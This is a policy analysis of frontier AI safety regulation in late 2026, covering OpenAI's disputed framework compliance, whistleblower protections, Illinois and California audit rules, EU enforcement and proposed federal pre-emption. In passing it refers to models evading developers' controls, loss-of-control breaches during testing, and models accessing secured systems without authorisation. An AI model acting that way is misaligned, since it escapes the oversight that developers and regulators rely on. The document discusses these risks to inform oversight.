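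The dispute therefore depends first on what OpenAI had promised. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its framework regardless of the autonomy tests. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on how good those tests were. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

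Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI should have settled its meaning before a model reached the threshold. If a company can clarify a promise in the same report that announces a release, vague wording protects it better than a modest but precise promise would. The case therefore supports the worry about vague promises more strongly than the framework revisions do.

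The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the office did sue, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about compliance but wouldn't excuse missing safeguards that the framework required.

The Midas Project's later *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that companies tend to put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict. It uses the GPT-5.3-Codex case as an example, so it doesn't independently support the group's original complaint. OpenAI's decision to pause its largest planned training run in August 2026 is evidence against the broader claim, at least when the risk is very high.

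An evaluation team can prevent this kind of dispute by defining each trigger with a test. "Long-range autonomy" could mean, for example, that a model completes half of a fixed set of tasks that take experts eight hours. Outsiders could still object to the threshold, but they would know whether the model had crossed it.

### Protection for staff who report problems

An evaluator may be the first person to know that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition should cover most people who test for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who notices a problem while doing unrelated work must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

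SB 53 protects employees who report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

Precise commitments also help evaluators report violations. If a company commits in its framework to 12 attempts at each task and managers cut them to three, an evaluator can report a clear violation. If the company commits only to "appropriate" testing, the evaluator may have to show a specific danger, which is much harder before anything has gone wrong.

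The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. That could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. California should consider adding outside evaluators to the list, at least when the company has already given them access to confidential information.

An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This high standard helps employees because the company holds most of the records. A court can also temporarily halt the retaliation and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

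Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the reports accuse. Both the Illinois law and California's SB 53 contain these requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as going beyond California's law. Illinois does add its emergency management agency to the recipients covered by its whistleblower protections. According to the firm, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

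### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois will also require each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has kept its commitments. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the compliance check to the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The incident-reporting deadline and the whistleblower rules are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them directly.

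The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

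The report has to describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how to improve
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

The table below shows what such an audit could establish for three typical promises.

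| Promise in the framework | What the auditor can check | What the audit can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Run 200 hacking tasks before each release | Whether the logs show all 200 tasks on the right version of the model | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Add filters if the model solves half of them | The score, and the date the filters went live | Whether half is a sensible threshold, and whether the filters work |
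| Have a safety group review the results | Who attended, and what they received | Whether the group reached the right conclusion |

A company with easy tests and a high threshold could therefore pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. But an auditor has to judge quality if the company promised it in its framework. If the company promised to use "the best available elicitation methods", for example, the auditor would have to ask what those methods are and whether the company used them.

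It is reasonable for audits to check procedure first, because an auditor can tell from records whether a test took place, but outside testers can't yet certify that a model is safe. The review of internal controls could be particularly useful, because it might reveal that a head of research had repeatedly overruled the evaluators.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. These redactions could make it hard for officials to judge a deviation. For example, if the only readable finding were "a material deviation in cyber testing", the Attorney General would know which area to investigate but couldn't tell from the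 report whether to sue.

### How much assurance the audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and recommends the lowest, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular AI system.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the company as a whole. This level is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible; the top one requires an audit that could withstand deliberate deception.

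The Illinois audit doesn't clearly match any one level of this scale. It resembles AAL-2 in that auditors see unredacted documents and review internal controls. But the paper's scale also includes evaluating a company's AI systems, which Illinois doesn't require. An audit that meets only the legal minimum probably gives no more assurance that a model is safe than AAL-1 does, and arguably less. A developer could hire an auditor to do more and use the same work to comply in Illinois.

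A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. The paper recommends new reviews after major releases and serious incidents because changes to a system can make some conclusions misleading within days or weeks. If a developer releases a model every three months, an audit that ends in January could miss the next three models.

The paper also proposes an independent body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Without one, a developer could look for the most lenient auditor.

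### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws begin to address the quality of auditors but do not require an audit.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods, independence and conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example after a cybersecurity lapse or a false statement in an audit report.

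The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That could help a company with a good report and hurt one that ignored a bad report.

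AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for registered auditors. They can't audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers dropped that provision, so an auditor can still hope during the audit to be hired by the company afterward.

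The most useful provision may be California's requirement that registered auditors describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they received. Illinois requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, but doesn't require it to describe what was missing. Readers of a California audit should find it easier to tell a thorough audit from one in which the company withheld its test logs.

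Illinois requires audits a year before California's auditor registry opens. Because "state law" in AB 1405 probably means California's law, an auditor who works only on Illinois compliance may never have to register. A developer that wants one audit for both states should choose an auditor who meets California's standards from the start.

According to MLex (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California bills and the Illinois law but would prefer a federal standard. The trade group BSA objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. That objection would be stronger against a mandatory audit. SB 813 also requires the agency to consider existing standards and gives it more than a year to do so.

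Support from large companies may also be partly self-interested. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before asking California to go further in August 2026, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could protect its lead by hindering competitors. Audits could have this effect, since a $3 million audit would cost 0.5% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million a year, but only 0.015% for one earning $20 billion.

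In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies also promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord includes no way to enforce this. An Illinois compliance audit would probably fulfill the promise. California could still enforce it against a company that copied it into its safety framework, or fine a company that made misleading claims about having kept it.

### Enforcement by early December 2026

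The EU was the first to act under its own AI rules, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He now thinks the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models have systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. His firm represents AI providers, so he has direct experience of the process, but the firm can also benefit when companies seek help with it.

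Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. An evaluation team should check its answers against the original logs, because the EU can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information even if its tests were sound.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, which should help the Office question companies' methods as well as their paperwork.

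California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't rely on SB 53, so the court could rule against OpenAI without deciding what it takes to comply with a safety framework.

New York has had an AI enforcement unit since November, but it can't penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No Illinois audit is due before 2028.

The EU's requests, its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's lawsuit are early steps, not penalties. They don't yet show how large a fine a poor evaluation would bring, or whether a court would accept a company's own reading of an ambiguous promise. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must also publish an anonymised report each year on what whistleblowers have disclosed. If those reports show many complaints that companies violated their frameworks, and no lawsuits follow, companies will have less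 reason to take their promises seriously.

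## How the requirements change

The rules an evaluation team must follow can change between the start of testing and the release date. The table lists the main ways this happens, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Route | Who can start it | Notice a developer gets | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer | As much as it gives itself | Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026 and its AI research threshold in July |
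| AI Office guidance and signatory taskforce | AI Office | No fixed period | In July 2026 the AI Office limited marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances |
| State rules and guidance | A state agency | Usually 60 days to comment on a formal rule in New York; no fixed period for guidance | New York's Department of Financial Services set a 30-day deadline for summaries of internal-use risk |
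| New statute | Legislators and the governor | Three to eighteen months so far | Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, to start in 2028 |
| Technical standard | A standards body, sometimes at a government's request | Often years of drafts | NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmarks shaped international guidance by July |

A company's revisions to its own safety framework can most easily take its evaluators by surprise. A team that designed a biology test around Anthropic's CB-2 definition in April 2026 could have been measuring the wrong thing by June. California law allows a company up to 30 days to publish a material change after making it, but evaluators need to know before the change takes effect. Each draft revision should therefore list the tests it would alter.

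The signatory taskforce consists of the companies that signed the Code. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently, according to Joel Christoph (2026) in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*. The taskforce can't amend the AI Act, but a company that ignored the AI Office's position would risk a dispute with its regulator. The July meeting took place 16 days before the EU's enforcement powers began, so a signatory that had relied on a rival's model to justify an August release had about two weeks to revise its justification.

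State agencies can also move quickly. New York opened its registration portal 52 days before large developers had to register.

Statutes give more notice, but their contents can change until the final vote. California lawmakers added a third-party evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill's final vote, according to CSIS. A team that had hired evaluators to meet that requirement would have acted too early, though it would have needed them anyway to comply with EU rules.

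### How a technical standard becomes binding

Following a technical standard is normally voluntary, but a law can give a standard legal effect. In the EU, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write one. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law, so officials who disagree have to show why the standard wasn't enough.

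A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it addresses. If it covered only cyber evaluations, a provider would still have to justify its biology tests another way. A standard would probably help Meta most, because Meta hasn't signed the Code and currently has to justify its methods without it. It would also affect signatories, because Article 55 lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

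That is unlikely to happen soon. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC has worked mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than frontier models. Christoph reports that the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up this work, with publication planned for late 2026. Even if they meet that date, evaluators will still have to get most of the detail from the Code.

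The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that covers matters such as responsibilities and risk processes. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, suggests drawing on ISO standards for AI audits (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). ISO/IEC 42001 could help an auditor review a company's internal controls, but it doesn't specify how hard testers must try to elicit a dangerous ability. NIST's work is closer to what evaluators need, although its guidance on benchmarks, misuse and human uplift has so far appeared as drafts.

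In the US, the state laws refer to national and international standards, but a document is binding only if the developer's framework promises to follow it. If the framework promises to follow "the current version" of a NIST document, NIST can change the developer's legal duties by publishing a revision, even though NIST isn't a regulator. It is safer to name a dated version and promise to review any replacement within, say, 90 days.

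### Could federal law replace the state laws?

A federal statute can displace state law on the same subject (pre-emption), but Congress hasn't yet done this for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried other methods. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal regulation already overrides some of them. The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Developers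 would be safer assuming EPIC is right, since a company that stopped following SB 53 because of an executive order would be relying on a court to excuse it later.

Federal pressure can still stop a state from acting. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans from large developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

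In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI, while letting states regulate its use. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would pre-empt so much state law that it would do more harm than good.

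Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would stay in force. The full text wasn't available by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

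The rewrite would protect the public better but give developers less certainty. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while New York's requirement to describe testing "in detail" might remain in force. If courts had to compare whole laws instead of individual provisions, it would be unclear which rules applied in a state whose law was stricter on frameworks but weaker on incidents.

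Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills. In March 2026 his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, neither EPIC's director nor the Utah lawmaker behind HB 286 expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. An evaluation team should therefore plan for the state laws to apply throughout 2027.

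### What the federal proposals would require developers to test

| Proposal | What the developer would test for | Who would check | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Catastrophic risks, under its own framework | Licensed auditors, every six months | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development |
| FRONTIER Act | CBRN and cyber weapons, autonomous crimes, loss of control | Yearly compliance auditor; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Blocks new state duties in three areas; the proposed rewrite spares stronger laws |
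| OpenAI's blueprint | Cyber and CBRN risks, loss of control, misalignment, progress towards AI that improves itself | CAISI before release; certified assessors; yearly auditor | Overrides state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Serious risks, which the published summaries don't list in full | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Overrides some state laws |

None of the four proposals, as their sponsors or news reports describe them, names a test or a score that would bar release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to allowing one. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, and could therefore require particular kinds of test without returning to Congress.

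The bill would also close several gaps in the state laws:

- It covers help with a "cyber weapon", so evaluators would have to measure how much a model helps human hackers as well as what it does alone.
- Adding a significant new feature can count as a substantial modification. Letting a released model control a user's computer would probably require a new transparency report, even without retraining.
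- Loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The breaches during testing in 2026 would have been much harder to leave unreported.
- Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a safeguard that arrived 60 days late could cost up to $60 million.

The bill would also change which developers are covered. Its middle tier includes developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would have to publish a framework, which the state laws don't require of it. A company with $800 million in annual revenue but $600 million in AI spending over three years would not have to publish one under the bill. If the bill also displaced the state laws, that company might have no duty to publish a framework.

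Developers in the top tier would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, not just whether they kept their promises. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can adapt as models change. That is an advantage over the Illinois audit. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. The Under Secretary's rules would need to prevent that result.

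Anthropic's draft sets narrower conditions for stopping a model. Reuters, citing Politico, reports that the government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order directly.

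Both bills include a 72-hour alert, but the period may start at different times. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Reuters describes Anthropic's version as starting when evaluators complete their assessment. Under that version, evaluators who found the danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment might not have to report it for another two months, so Congress should start the period when evaluators find the danger.

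According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft is an early, private text, so its details may change. Anthropic's published framework would cover developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

Under some rival bills, a model's legality would depend on evaluation results. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and the ability to access secured systems without authorisation. Models arguably showed the ability to access secured systems in this way in 2026. Evaluators would need to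 know how many criteria a model must meet and how well, or two competent teams could disagree about whether the same release was a crime.

### Rules that depend on tests nobody has agreed

OpenAI's blueprint would require OpenAI and its most capable rivals to submit models to CAISI before release. Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the plan relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The plan leaves CAISI to develop these methods later with the companies it would be testing.

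Khan is right about self-improvement. A company can measure how much code its models write, but nobody has agreed what figure would show that AI research was escaping human control. Her objection is weaker for cyberattacks and biology, where evaluators already have cyber ranges and uplift studies, although they still disagree about which results would indicate danger. A law could start with those tests and add others as the science improves.

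OpenAI partly anticipates the problem by proposing mandatory tests only once CAISI has enough expertise. But under its proposal, developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI could never block a release. Khan suggests a time-limited extension for missed deadlines instead, which would be better because a regulator is most likely to run late when a model is unusually complex or several arrive at once.

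Khan's more urgent worry is that Congress could cancel state laws before a federal system works. This might happen under the FRONTIER Act's deadlines. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules on frameworks would be due by 28 August, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework. If the government licensed the first suitable verifier on 1 December 2027, the largest developers would not have to hire one until December 2028. If the Act pre-empted state laws from the day it was enacted, developers could go a year without a binding duty to publish a framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

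### Rules outside the EU and the US

Of the five countries below, only South Korea has a binding law that resembles the EU and US state rules for frontier models.

| Country | Legal status | What it means for evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that meet further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
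| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, which focuses largely on prohibited content |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, voluntary, September 2025 | Recommends attention to severe risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | Sets no mandatory tests; the Japan AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guidance on evaluation and red teaming |
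| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Developers can give the AI Security Institute access to models voluntarily |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption, voluntary, October 2025 | Recommends testing systems before use and monitoring them afterwards |

A developer could reuse much of its EU risk assessment in South Korea. The Chinese assessment is different because Chinese rules prohibit some political answers, which a model can give even if it is harmless in a biology test.

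### One evaluation program or several?

No government has to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science coordinates testing methods among ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan, South Korea and Australia. But Christoph points out that a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore can't easily reuse an evaluation report that a company wrote for the AI Office.

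California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies California's. This arrangement doesn't cover test results or reports made under EU law.

Christoph proposes a common summary for every evaluation, covering the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistics and the risks tested. Regulators could then set different standards while reading the same evidence. This is more realistic than asking them to agree on what is safe, and a company can adopt such a summary without waiting for regulators.

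The main alternative is a separate program for each jurisdiction, with lighter tests where the law allows. A company could then release a model in the US without waiting for the outside evaluation that the Code requires. Separate programs make little sense for a developer that plans to release the same model in Europe a few weeks later. If EU tests cost $4 million and separate US tests cost $1.5 million, running both costs $5.5 million, while adding $300,000 of state-specific work to the EU tests would bring the total to $4.3 million.

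Separate programs can also produce conflicting results. If a company's threshold is 50% of hacking tasks solved, and its model solves 45% in the US program and 55% in the European one, the company can't safely tell California that the model is below the threshold. The European result would be evidence that the statement was misleading.

Building everything to the strictest rule is difficult because no jurisdiction is strictest on every point. The EU has the most demanding tests, US state laws name crimes that a model commits autonomously, and Illinois will require an audit. Copying every EU commitment into a California framework would also make each one enforceable in California.

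A developer should therefore run one set of tests to the EU standard, add the few that other laws require, and write separate filings from the same evidence. The developer should still let outside evaluators use their own methods, since a single program could repeat the same mistake everywhere. Chinese content tests can remain separate, and a company that doesn't offer its model in China doesn't need to run them.
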